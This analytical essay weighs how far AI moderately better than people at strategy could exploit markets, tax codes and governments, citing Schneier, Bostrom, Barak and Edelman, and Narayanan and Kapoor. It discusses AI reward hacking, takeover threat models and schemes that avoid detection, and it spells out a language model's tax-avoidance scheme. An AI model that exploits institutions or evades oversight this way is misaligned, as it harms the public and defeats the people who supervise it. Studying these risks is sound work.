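# How exploitable human institutions are to AI that is moderately better than people at strategy

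## The question and how past cases bear on it

If an AI were only moderately better at strategy than the best people, how much could it take from markets, regulators and governments before somebody stopped it? This is harder to answer than the same question about an AI of practically unlimited intelligence, which discussions in AI safety and AI governance often assume.

Past cases are relevant because all of these institutions have lost money or control to people who were somewhat better at strategy than the people guarding them. Some of these cases are still in dispute. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of influencing the prices of bank shares, and seized 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million) in alleged unlawful gains. The firm deposited the money but denies manipulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street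 Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). As of 21 October 2026, an appeals tribunal had not yet ruled on the firm's request for more of the regulator's records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in 72 simulated rule systems. The models found loopholes that nobody had told them to look for.

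An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the people and bodies that apply them, such as a market, a tax system or a ministry. Exploitation means gaining from an institution in a way that defeats its purpose, whether or not the law forbids it. Other writers use narrower terms. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), defines a hack as "following the rules, but subverting their intent", and the "societal hacking" that Liu and colleagues study also stays within the letter of the rules. The wider term suits the question better because an exploiter free to use any means will mix legal and illegal ones, and courts can take years to decide which are which.

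A strategic optimizer is a person, firm or AI system that searches systematically for the plan that best serves its goal, taking into account how others will respond. The definition covers both an AI told to search the tax code for savings and an AI that happens to find a loophole while pursuing another goal. Schneier considered the second case more dangerous because people might never find out about it.

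### How much is "moderately better"?

A moderately superhuman system is reliably better than the best human specialists at a task, by a margin like that between one strong professional and another. Chess offers a way to put a number on such a margin. The Elo system, named after the chess master Arpad Elo, gives every player a rating. The difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half:

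expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and one of 400 points about 91%. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses much the same conversion from rating differences to expected scores when it updates its list. Leads of 100 points are common even among elite players. On the July 2015 list, four players were rated above 2800 and another forty between 2700 and 2799. A moderately superhuman strategist would have roughly the same advantage over the best people as the world's top player has over the thirtieth, so it would be the clear favourite but would still lose some games.

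Small advantages add up over repeated games. If there are no draws and the stronger side wins 64% of single games, it wins most of the games in a 25-game match about 93% of the time. An institution that faces the same opponent every trading day is in a similar position.

The chess number is only a loose guide for several reasons, one of which is luck. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) builds Elo-style ratings from more than four million online games. In chess the ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of over 170 points. In poker and in skat, a German card game, it did not exceed 30. Replacing every second chess game with a coin toss cut the spread in chess to 45, still wider than in either card game. On the usual Elo scale, 30 points are worth an expected score of about 54%, so a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has very little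 advantage in any single game, and the difference takes roughly a hundred games to show. Markets and politics surely involve more luck than chess, but nobody has measured how much more on this scale.

A single rating can also misstate who beats whom. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that Elo ratings are additive, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Games such as rock-paper-scissors violate this because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the ratings can fail even where a clear order exists. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. B's average score is then 72% against A's 55%, and Elo ranks B first, although A is the better player in every pairing. An AI that overwhelmed weakly defended institutions could likewise earn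 a high average and still lose to the well-defended ones.

According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), earlier research found that circular match-ups, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common among players of medium skill and rarest among the best players. That would make a single skill rating more reliable for experts than for middling players, at least in games. We don't know whether financial regulation or coalition politics follows the same pattern.

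The largest difference is that the rules of chess are fixed, whereas a regulator can rewrite its rules halfway through, freeze an account, or refuse to deal with a counterparty at all. Repeated play also favours an exploiter only until somebody notices the scheme. A chess player who loses a game is down one point, but an exploiter who is discovered can lose everything gained so far and go to prison.

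### Four kinds of exploitation

Arbitrage means buying and selling the same or an equivalent thing in two markets at once to profit from a difference in price. It is legal and tends to bring the prices together. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a commodity or a stock index. An option is a derivative that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a price fixed in advance.

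A loophole is a gap between what a rule says and what it was meant to achieve, which people can use without breaking the rule's wording. Schneier gives an example of a flaw that wasn't a loophole, a typing error in the 2017 US tax law. It made military death benefits count as earned income and left bereaved families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less. The same law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, and some taxpayers tried to use a loophole by paying their 2018 property taxes in 2017. The tax authority closed most of it before the end of that year.

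Market manipulation is trading or reporting meant to move a price so that another position profits. A trader who holds options that pay out when an index falls might sell shares in that index at a loss to push the index down, and collect more on the options than the share sales cost. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines an artificial price as one that manipulation has made higher or lower than supply and demand would have. A manipulation case under US commodities law has traditionally required proof that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the accused caused the artificial price and specifically intended to.

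Fraud is gaining something by deceiving people about facts, for example with invented invoices, false accounts or nonexistent customers. It clearly breaks the rules and depends on nobody checking.

Influencing the rule-makers means acting a step earlier, on the people who write or apply the rules, through lobbying, donations, job offers or placing allies in office. Schneier compares a provision that a lobbyist slips into a tax bill to a backdoor that a programmer hides in software. Both the lobbyist and the programmer target the process that produces the law or the software.

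Real schemes are hard to classify. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* that practitioners disagreed about the firm's trades. Market-makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times, tended to side with the regulator, while bankers accepted the explanation that Jane Street was engaged in arbitrage. Most wanted more details. The same trades can be arbitrage or manipulation depending on the trader's intent, and a strategist who understands this will choose trades that can be explained innocently.

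### How to read the record

Four measures make cases as different as a tax scheme and an index trade comparable.

- The amount taken, in money or, where power was the prize, in offices or decisions.
- The share of the system affected. A billion dollars would ruin a small pension fund and barely register in US federal tax receipts.
- The time undetected, from the start of the scheme to the point at which someone able to act learns of it.
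- The share recovered, meaning how much of the value taken was later returned or paid in penalties.

An institution can discover an exploit long before stopping it. According to SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, the exchange received a request on 23 July 2024 to examine the firm's trading. SEBI issued the order on 3 July 2025, more than eleven months later. Patching the rules so that the exploit no longer works is a further step.

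The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) already collects figures of this kind for ordinary workplace fraud. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, fourteen times as much, which means that a small number of very large cases account for most of the money. A typical case ran for 12 months before detection. The examiners also estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. This estimate is professional opinion about all fraud, including fraud nobody has found, while the case figures cover only detected fraud.

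Such records suggest a minimum for what an AI could achieve. If a person with certain capital, access and legal permission took a given sum, a better strategist in the same position could have followed the same plan, and would have changed it only to do better. This reasoning has two limits. First, it applies to the institution as it was before any flaws were fixed, so for today's institutions it is evidence about how many similar flaws remain. Second, famous successes involve luck. Of a hundred traders who try similar schemes, the one who makes the newspapers probably had favourable markets and inattentive supervisors, so an AI in the same position should expect the average result of the hundred rather than the best.

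This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases people can see differ from those they cannot. Here it can make institutions look either more or less exploitable than they are.

The known cases leave out schemes that were never detected, and those are likely to be the better ones. If half of all schemes are clumsy, with a 50% chance of being discovered in each year they run, and half are careful, with a 5% chance, then after ten years investigators will have found nearly all of the clumsy schemes and about 40% of the careful ones. Clumsy schemes would make up 71% of the known cases, though they were only half of those attempted. Anyone who treated the known cases as typical would think schemes are cruder and shorter-lived than they are, and would underestimate what a careful strategist can take.

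Failed attempts are missing too. There is usually no trace of a trader whose manipulation lost money, a company whose lawyers dropped a tax scheme after one sceptical phone call, or a politician who never found a second supporter for a planned takeover. Their absence makes institutions look easier to exploit than they are, because the record shows how much successful schemes brought in but not how many attempts were made for each success. The two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The missing schemes mostly affect estimates of how much a success is worth, while the missing failures mostly affect estimates of how likely success is, and both quantities are needed.

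### Where an AI differs from a human exploiter

The argument for a minimum was based on an AI in the same position as the person. In practice, the AI's position would differ in at least six ways, most of which would matter even if it planned no better than a competent professional.

- A fraudster or a tax lawyer is one person, while an operator can run thousands of copies of a model, each working on a different rule. Even simple automation benefits from this. In the Belfer Center essay Schneier mentions DoNotPay, a service for contesting parking tickets, which by 2021 had helped to overturn hundreds of thousands of them in cities such as London and New York. Copies also share their habits, though, so an inspector who learns to recognise one has a good start on the rest.
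- Work that takes people months may take an AI hours. This counts for most where the institution itself moves quickly, as a market does. An AI that has to wait for a court date or an election waits as long as anyone else.
- A loophole worth $500 does not repay an afternoon of a specialist's time. It may well repay a few dollars of computing, which brings into play a great many small flaws that have survived because they were not worth anyone's trouble.
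- Large human schemes need accomplices, and accomplices talk. Employees supplied more than half of the tips in ACFE's cases. An AI that does the bookkeeping, the correspondence and the trading itself leaves fewer people in a position to report it.
- People fear prison and disgrace, and they have limited time; Schneier argues that such limits hold back even sociopaths. Software need not share them. The person or company operating it usually does, and a developer can retrain or switch off a system without a trial. Laws that turn on intent are a further difficulty, since it is unclear how a prosecutor would prove what a program specifically intended.
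- An AI cannot at present open a brokerage account, hold a banking licence or stand for office in its own name. It has to act through a person or a company that can, and that person or company can refuse, make mistakes, or attract the attention of the authorities.

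## The view that institutions are easy to exploit

Bruce Schneier has made the fullest case for this view, first in a 2021 report for the Belfer Center and then in a 2023 book, *A Hacker's Mind*. He starts by comparing a tax code to a computer program, since it takes in a year's financial information and puts out the amount owed. Large programs contain mistakes that attackers can use, and loopholes are the tax code's equivalent. Thousands of lawyers and accountants make a living by looking for them. The US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Some loopholes depend on how the laws of several countries happen to interact. American technology companies used one involving three countries, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", to move profits to low-tax jurisdictions.

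In *New Book*, his announcement of *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier says that speed, scale, scope and sophistication would change if AI did the search for loopholes. An AI could work faster, run in many copies, and follow combinations of rules too long for a person to keep in mind. The damage would spread further as banks, courts and employers hand more decisions to software. Legislatures would still repair the rules at their usual pace, and in tax law it can be unclear whether Congress, the courts or the tax authority should repair them.

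In 2021 most of the evidence came from computer security. Harvard Magazine describes a 2016 contest in Las Vegas in which AI systems attacked one another's software for ten hours. The winner, Mayhem, also entered the contest for human teams and came last. Schneier guessed that AI systems would routinely beat such teams in less than a decade. An essay of 9 November 2026, listed among his *Latest Essays*, describes AI systems as already learning to exploit loopholes in everything from software to tax law. On his blog, under *Entries Tagged "LLM"*, he argues that models that can find hundreds of flaws in complex software should do equally well with the tax code. He is confident that the big investment banks are secretly trying this, but that is a guess that nobody outside the banks can check.

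### The argument in four premises

Other writers reach similar conclusions from strategy and history. Taken together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rules are incomplete, so some actions that they permit defeat their purpose.
2. The people who guard an institution have tuned its defences to the attackers they have met so far.
3. A modest lead in strategy is enough to find openings that earlier attackers missed.
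4. The gains from a new opening compound before anyone closes it.

If all four hold for an institution, a moderately superhuman AI could take a great deal from it.

Of the four premises, only the incompleteness of rules is nearly a logical truth, since no finite text can cover every case. Schneier compares it with Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. The comparison adds little, because Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems that can express arithmetic, and a gap in a tax code might not be profitable for anyone. How many profitable gaps remain is an empirical question. The other three premises are entirely empirical and may be true of some institutions but not others.

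Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, asserts that the US tax authority could not deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands. That is plausible, because the agency has only ever had to keep up with human lawyers. A similar claim is less obviously true of a stock exchange, whose surveillance staff already watch automated traders.

### Whether a modest lead is enough

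In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the abilities an AI would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, lists six of these "superpowers". Two are directly relevant to institutions. "Strategizing" means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, and "social manipulation" means winning support and steering what people do. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was slightly better than the best human strategist would have none of the six. His account identifies which skills matter but doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from a small lead in them.

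*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) sets a lower threshold than Bostrom's. It defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which can fall well short of world domination. Sotala adds that an AI might aim only for a position in which it can act more autonomously. Draining a pension fund or rigging a share price takes far less than a major strategic advantage. The case for easy exploitation therefore doesn't depend on an AI reaching either threshold, but it does require some reason to think that extra skill leads to extra gains.

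The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence reliably brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans an enormous gain in power. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such gain. Bostrom had also compared a superintelligent computer and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not run the world.

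History might be a better guide than analogies with animals. In one essay, the economist James Miller pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with past cases in which something similar did serious harm. His examples of small groups that overpowered larger ones include the conquistadors and Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom that used somewhat better ships, guns and navigation to win trading monopolies along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Miller argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger lead than any of these people had. If so, his precedents fit a moderately superhuman AI better than the system he is worried about, because the winners were ordinary humans with a limited advantage.

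These conquests are weaker evidence than they look, partly because Miller's list leaves out the expeditions that ended in defeat. The winners also had advantages besides strategy. Portuguese captains had cannon, and disease had already weakened the Inca population when Pizarro arrived. An AI that was only better at planning would lack such advantages.

Miller's account of the British East India Company gives an example of compounding gains. The company began with trade, acquired an army, used it to gain the right to collect taxes, and ended up governing large parts of India. Participants in the *Superintelligence* reading group argued over a modern equivalent, an AI that only buys and sells shares but gathers trillions of dollars. One objected that governments would shut the stock markets for good before they accepted such dominance by a single trader. An exploiter that grew its money by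 20% a year could attract little notice, but it would need 38 years to multiply the money a thousandfold. Doubling the money every year would achieve this in ten years, but would give the authorities a strong reason to act.

Schneier expects defenders to beat exploiters in the long run, because a legislator, a newspaper or a watchdog could run the same kind of AI on a draft law and publish the loopholes before the law passes. The dangerous period is the transition, when AI can search decades of existing law that nobody has tested this way.

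### Dysfunction and profit

People who think institutions are easy to exploit often point to how badly they work, but this inference is unsafe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, examined it in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which separates three properties. A market is efficient relative to an observer if they can't predict the average direction in which its prices will move. A system is inexploitable if nobody can gain by knowing when it is wrong. The system is adequate if people in it have already taken the obvious cheap opportunities to do its job, such as saving ten thousand lives for $100,000.

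A housing market can be inefficient and still inexploitable. Suppose 20,000 buyers believe that prices in a town can only rise, and they compete for 10,000 houses. Professional investors can see that the local oil business may collapse and that house prices would then fall. In a share market they would sell short, borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back at a lower price after the fall. Nobody can do this with an individual house, so prices stay too high and later drop, and the investors who foresaw the drop earn nothing from it.

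Yudkowsky's example of a public institution is the Bank of Japan. He and a number of well-known economists believed that it was creating too little money and that this mistake was costing the country trillions of dollars. Investors evidently agreed, because they drove Japanese asset prices up sharply as soon as they learned that the bank would change course. While the mistake lasted, everyone could see it, but only the bank could correct it and no outsider could profit from it.

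So visible dysfunction doesn't prove that an institution is exploitable. An outsider can exploit a flaw only if they can act on it, they would gain from doing so, and better-placed rivals haven't already exploited it. Greater strategic skill mainly helps against rivals. This is why Yudkowsky defines efficiency relative to the observer. Share prices that are efficient for an ordinary investor may not be efficient for the best hedge fund, and he did not think they would be for a superintelligence. Skill helps much less when a market is missing, or when a decision belongs to someone the AI can't persuade.

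Fees, taxes and betting limits can make a pricing error not worth exploiting. During the 2016 US election, prices on the prediction market PredictIt implied a 60% chance that Hillary Clinton would win, while prices on BetFair implied 80%. Anyone able to buy Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump at 20 cents on BetFair would have paid 80 cents for a certain dollar. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, and winners also owed income tax. Yudkowsky estimated that buying the Clinton contracts would earn him little more than $30 on average, and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. An AI would face the same fees, taxes and cap, but placing the bets would take it almost no effort, so $30 might be enough to make it act.

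Yudkowsky also points out that how exploitable a system is depends on what one is trying to get from it. Money and fame are hard to get because so many capable people are after them, but things that few people compete for can be easy. He treated his wife's winter depression by hanging some 130 bright bulbs around their flat, after looking for a study of the idea and finding none. It seems to have worked, although he saw no way to get rich from it. An AI seeking money would therefore face many capable competitors, while one seeking something few people guard, such as influence over an obscure technical committee, might meet much less resistance.

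This reasoning counts against part of Schneier's case. If thousands of well-paid specialists already search the tax code for loopholes, they have probably found most of the ones that people of their ability can find. A moderately better searcher would be left with loopholes slightly too hard for the specialists to find and those too small to justify their fees.

### Ambiguity as a defence

The main objection to treating law as code is that most human rules are too vague for a machine to search for loopholes. Schneier partly agrees. In 2021 he wrote that an AI needs rules in a form a computer can process, a precise goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. Chess meets these conditions but ice hockey doesn't, and he thought it would be a long time before an AI invented something like the curved hockey stick, which let players shoot faster and which no rule had mentioned. He expected AI to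 exploit financial rules first because they are designed for calculation. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), a report on one of his talks, repeats that "what matters is the amount of ambiguity in the system", but suggests that AI could overcome the problem.

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) translates tax law into a formal language and uses a planning program to search the result for loopholes. Translating even a few sections of a tax code is slow and expensive. Language models have made this translation less necessary because they can work on the legal text itself.

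In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested how well language models devise tax-avoidance schemes. They assembled 36 known American schemes, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. For each one, they gave two models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme, which a tax lawyer then graded. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 schemes that worked and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven, so a quarter of the 72 attempts succeeded. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

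One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It combines a common trust fund, which is a pooled investment fund run by a bank, with a straddle, which is a pair of positions in which one gains what the other loses. The taxpayer starts as the largest participant. The fund closes the losing position and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. The other participants then pay in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning position. If one position lost $100, the other gained $100, and the taxpayer's share fell from 90% to 10% in between, the taxpayer would report $90 of losses and $10 of gains, although the straddle broke even overall. Closing both positions in the same tax year avoids the limits Congress placed on straddles.

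The models were much worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme no longer worked, then asked newer models whether it was still legally arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. A user would still have needed a lawyer to sort the good ideas from the bad, and many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. Writing up and verifying each known scheme took an expert at least nine hours. If checking a model's proposal took as long and one in four worked, each working scheme would cost about $36,000 in fees. A large company would pay that, but the small loopholes that cheap AI was supposed to open up would not be worth the fees. The models also had an easier task than a real search, since the researchers had already picked out the relevant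 passages from tens of thousands of pages.

Vagueness may even help the exploiter once a machine can read legal text. Schneier considers systems that run on flexible norms more open to hacking by people, because they leave more room for interpretation. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe how this works in tax. A disclosed scheme can escape penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the law, even if a court would reject it, and many taxpayers hope that no court ever examines theirs. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects legal doctrine to become more malleable as AI agents use it, since they could negotiate contracts and pursue lawsuits to achieve their goals. But judges can also use vagueness, by reading an unclear rule against someone who is plainly abusing it.

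Language models have done less to remove the need for feedback than to remove the other requirements. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can run the attack and learn within seconds whether it works. An AI that devises a tax scheme has to wait for an audit or a court ruling, which often takes years and sometimes never comes. AI's success at finding flaws in software is therefore weaker evidence about tax law than Schneier takes it to be. It is better evidence about financial markets, where a trader can often see within minutes whether an order has moved the price.

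## The view that institutions hold up against better strategists

Slow feedback is also one of the main reasons to think institutions would hold up. In November 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that being cleverer helps a planner little when results take years. They were responding to the fear that AI would take control from humanity altogether, and they accepted for the sake of argument that some future system would far outperform everyone alive in many fields. If their argument holds for such a system, it should hold even more strongly for one only moderately better than the best people.

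### Why foresight stops paying

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before construction, so designing a bridge is a short-term goal. Nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out, so devising one is a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman claim that analytic ability helps less the longer it takes to judge the result.

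Their model is weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but for a date months away the best anyone can do is quote the seasonal average. They expect much the same of economies and politics, where huge numbers of people react to one another. A little arithmetic shows why skill buys so little in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error *e* that doubles every *τ* days, and becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

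T = τ × log₂(E / e) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the forecast by less than a week, and a thousandfold improvement extends it by about 20 days. This is only an analogy for human affairs, since nobody has measured how fast errors double in coalition politics.

However, much exploitation is short-term. Barak and Edelman count picking shares to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, and they expected AI to overtake people at hacking and marketing. Their argument therefore gives little reason to think a stock exchange would hold up, but more reason to think a parliament would, because an exploiter could probably capture a parliament only over many years.

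Chaos is a bigger problem for forecasters than for people who keep adjusting. A ship's captain can't predict the weather a month ahead but reaches port by changing course. The East India Company came to govern much of India without a hundred-year plan. An AI that made slightly better choices at each step could succeed over a decade without having foreseen how events would unfold. The best reply is that rivals can adjust too, using what they learn from the AI's earlier actions.

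### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman also think an AI with long-term plans should be compared with people equipped with short-term AI, such as tools that write code or search records, rather than with unaided humans, as is usual. A chess grandmaster plays without a computer, but a bank or a ministry under attack would use every program it could get.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. If an AI adviser can explain how a plan would raise revenue or market share, the human executive can adopt it too. The all-AI firm gains an edge only from plans that are very good but impossible to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work outside games, or that a sensible board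 would follow one blindly.

On their account, an AI takeover would succeed only if systems with long-term goals dominated all other systems in several key fields. Exploitation requires much less, because an exploiter only has to find one defender that has no good tools or doesn't use them.

Defenders have one advantage because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. Legal arguments are harder to check, as the tax schemes in Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests showed.

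Chess is an awkward precedent for this view. Teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman could find no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the human no longer added anything. An institution could still hold up, but it would need software as good as the exploiter's and would have to let somebody act quickly on the results.

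### The Swedish army tests

Barak and Edelman argue that if analytic ability were the key to power, societies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1% in it, about three standard deviations above the mean. To show that societies don't, they use figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the Swedish army's tests of young men to their later careers. The average score on the tests is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

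| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
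| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Another study of Swedish chief executives, reported by Science Norway, found a similar pattern. Those executives were in the top 5% on a combination of traits, but the researchers said they did not form a "cognitive elite".

These figures are weak evidence. They cover men born between 1951 and 1980, who took the tests at 18 or 19, usually long before they led anything. They also reflect how people get into jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that success as an executive depended equally on sixteen unrelated traits, one of them analytic ability, and that boards always picked the top 0.1% on the total. The average executive would be 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total but only 3.37/√16, or 0.84, on each trait. That is close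 to the Swedish figure for large firms, even though analytic ability matters as much as any other trait in this example.

The same example partly supports Barak and Edelman, because raising one trait by three standard deviations would raise the total by only 0.75. An AI that was better only at planning would gain modestly, but one that was also more persuasive, more patient and better at keeping records would gain much more.

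In the table, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm. Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics. Politicians were clearly more able than the people they represented, and selection for ability got stronger at each step from failed candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament.

Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that firms might do better with cleverer bosses, but they think firms that pay their bosses so much are unlikely to keep hiring less clever ones. Yet they also write that people disagree about how good even human chief executives are, and a board that can't tell a good one from a bad one could keep hiring the wrong people for a long time.

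The Swedish data cover only people, so they provide no evidence about an agent far outside the human range. They are somewhat more relevant to a moderately superhuman AI, which would be only just outside that range. But the army rated IQ and leadership potential, and neither is the same as skill at strategy.

### What has changed since 2022

The essay's description of AI is now out of date. In 2022 Barak and Edelman could write that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Their reason was that if each step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a risk of 1% per step, a system completes 100 steps 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

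This premise is now out of date. Developers use reinforcement learning to train their leading models in mathematics, programming and other computer work, and some of these models can work unattended for days. The calculation assumed that a system couldn't undo a mistake or earn any reward for partial progress. A system can do both in programming, but mostly can't when it is trying to win a finance minister's confidence over three years.

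Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. AI now has an advantage over much longer horizons than it did in 2022, but there is little evidence yet that this advantage extends to plans lasting years.

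Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, and is less reassuring about institutions than the 2022 essay was. In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) writes that capabilities are still improving exponentially and that AI models can monitor one another, but that society is not ready for AI. A July 2026 post on Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, considers how things could go badly wrong by 2030, or perhaps 2035 or 2040.

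In online comments, Barak compares deployed AI to many employees who can check on one another, rather than a single super-employee. The comparison would hold less well if models turned out to have lasting goals of their own that stayed the same whether they were acting or monitoring, or if companies replaced the many separate agents with a single one that knows everything and talks to everyone. In either case, a regulator would have less reason to trust one AI to inspect the work of another.

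### Limits on prediction and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

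In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan distinguishes tasks by what limits human performance and argues that most aren't like chess. In chess the limit is computation, so a computer can go far beyond people. In writing, the task itself may leave little room for improvement. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and more thinking can't replace the missing experiments.

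He and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is close to a real test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a tournament in which an AI came third, behind two people.

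On persuasion, the reader pointed out that people who notice someone working against their goals work out what is happening and change their behaviour, so the persuader has to keep adapting. This protects people better against repeated manipulation than against a fraud that has to work only once. The prediction also leaves out much political influence. When a lobbyist offers an official a well-paid job, the public interest suffers but the official's own interest doesn't, so the official may need very little persuading.

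By November 2026 the emphasis of this position had shifted. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform to keep serving that purpose, which is well short of claiming that today's institutions would hold up as they are. They also call resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

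Slow organisational change may even favour exploiters. A trading firm can adopt a new model within days, whereas a tax authority may first need a budget, a procurement process and new legal powers. Institutions would have time to adapt if exploiters were also large, slow organisations, but an exploiter can be a small organisation or one person with a brokerage account.

### Competition and separate lines of defence

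More generally, economists have reason to doubt that a strategic advantage would last, because visible profits attract competitors. If an AI found that a share regularly rose between Monday and Friday, other traders would see the pattern or the profits and buy on Monday too. This would raise Monday's price until little gain remained.

The argument works much less well for taxes. When a second company copies a loophole, the first still saves just as much, and the treasury loses revenue from both. But the authorities are more likely to notice a loophole when hundreds of companies use it.

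In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate, and much less from brilliant scheming. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone. One reader replied that intelligence still matters, because leaders need it alongside other qualities. An AI could also work through a company or official that already has authority.

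An exploiter who gets past the regulator can still be exposed by others. Rivals who lose money can complain or sue, courts can order a firm to hand over documents, and journalists can publish what an agency would rather ignore. Each has its own reasons to investigate, so deceiving or corrupting one doesn't stop the others. Suppose that a regulator, rivals, private lawsuits and the press each had a 30% chance of exposing a scheme within a year. The chance that at least one would expose it is 76% if their chances are independent, but only 30% if all four depend on the same leaked document.

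More ambitious schemes generally have to get past more of these defences. The physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that the logistics of carrying out a coordinated global operation undetected would be impossible. That is a reasonable objection to stories of sudden takeover, but a scheme confined to one market or tax rule doesn't need logistics on that scale.

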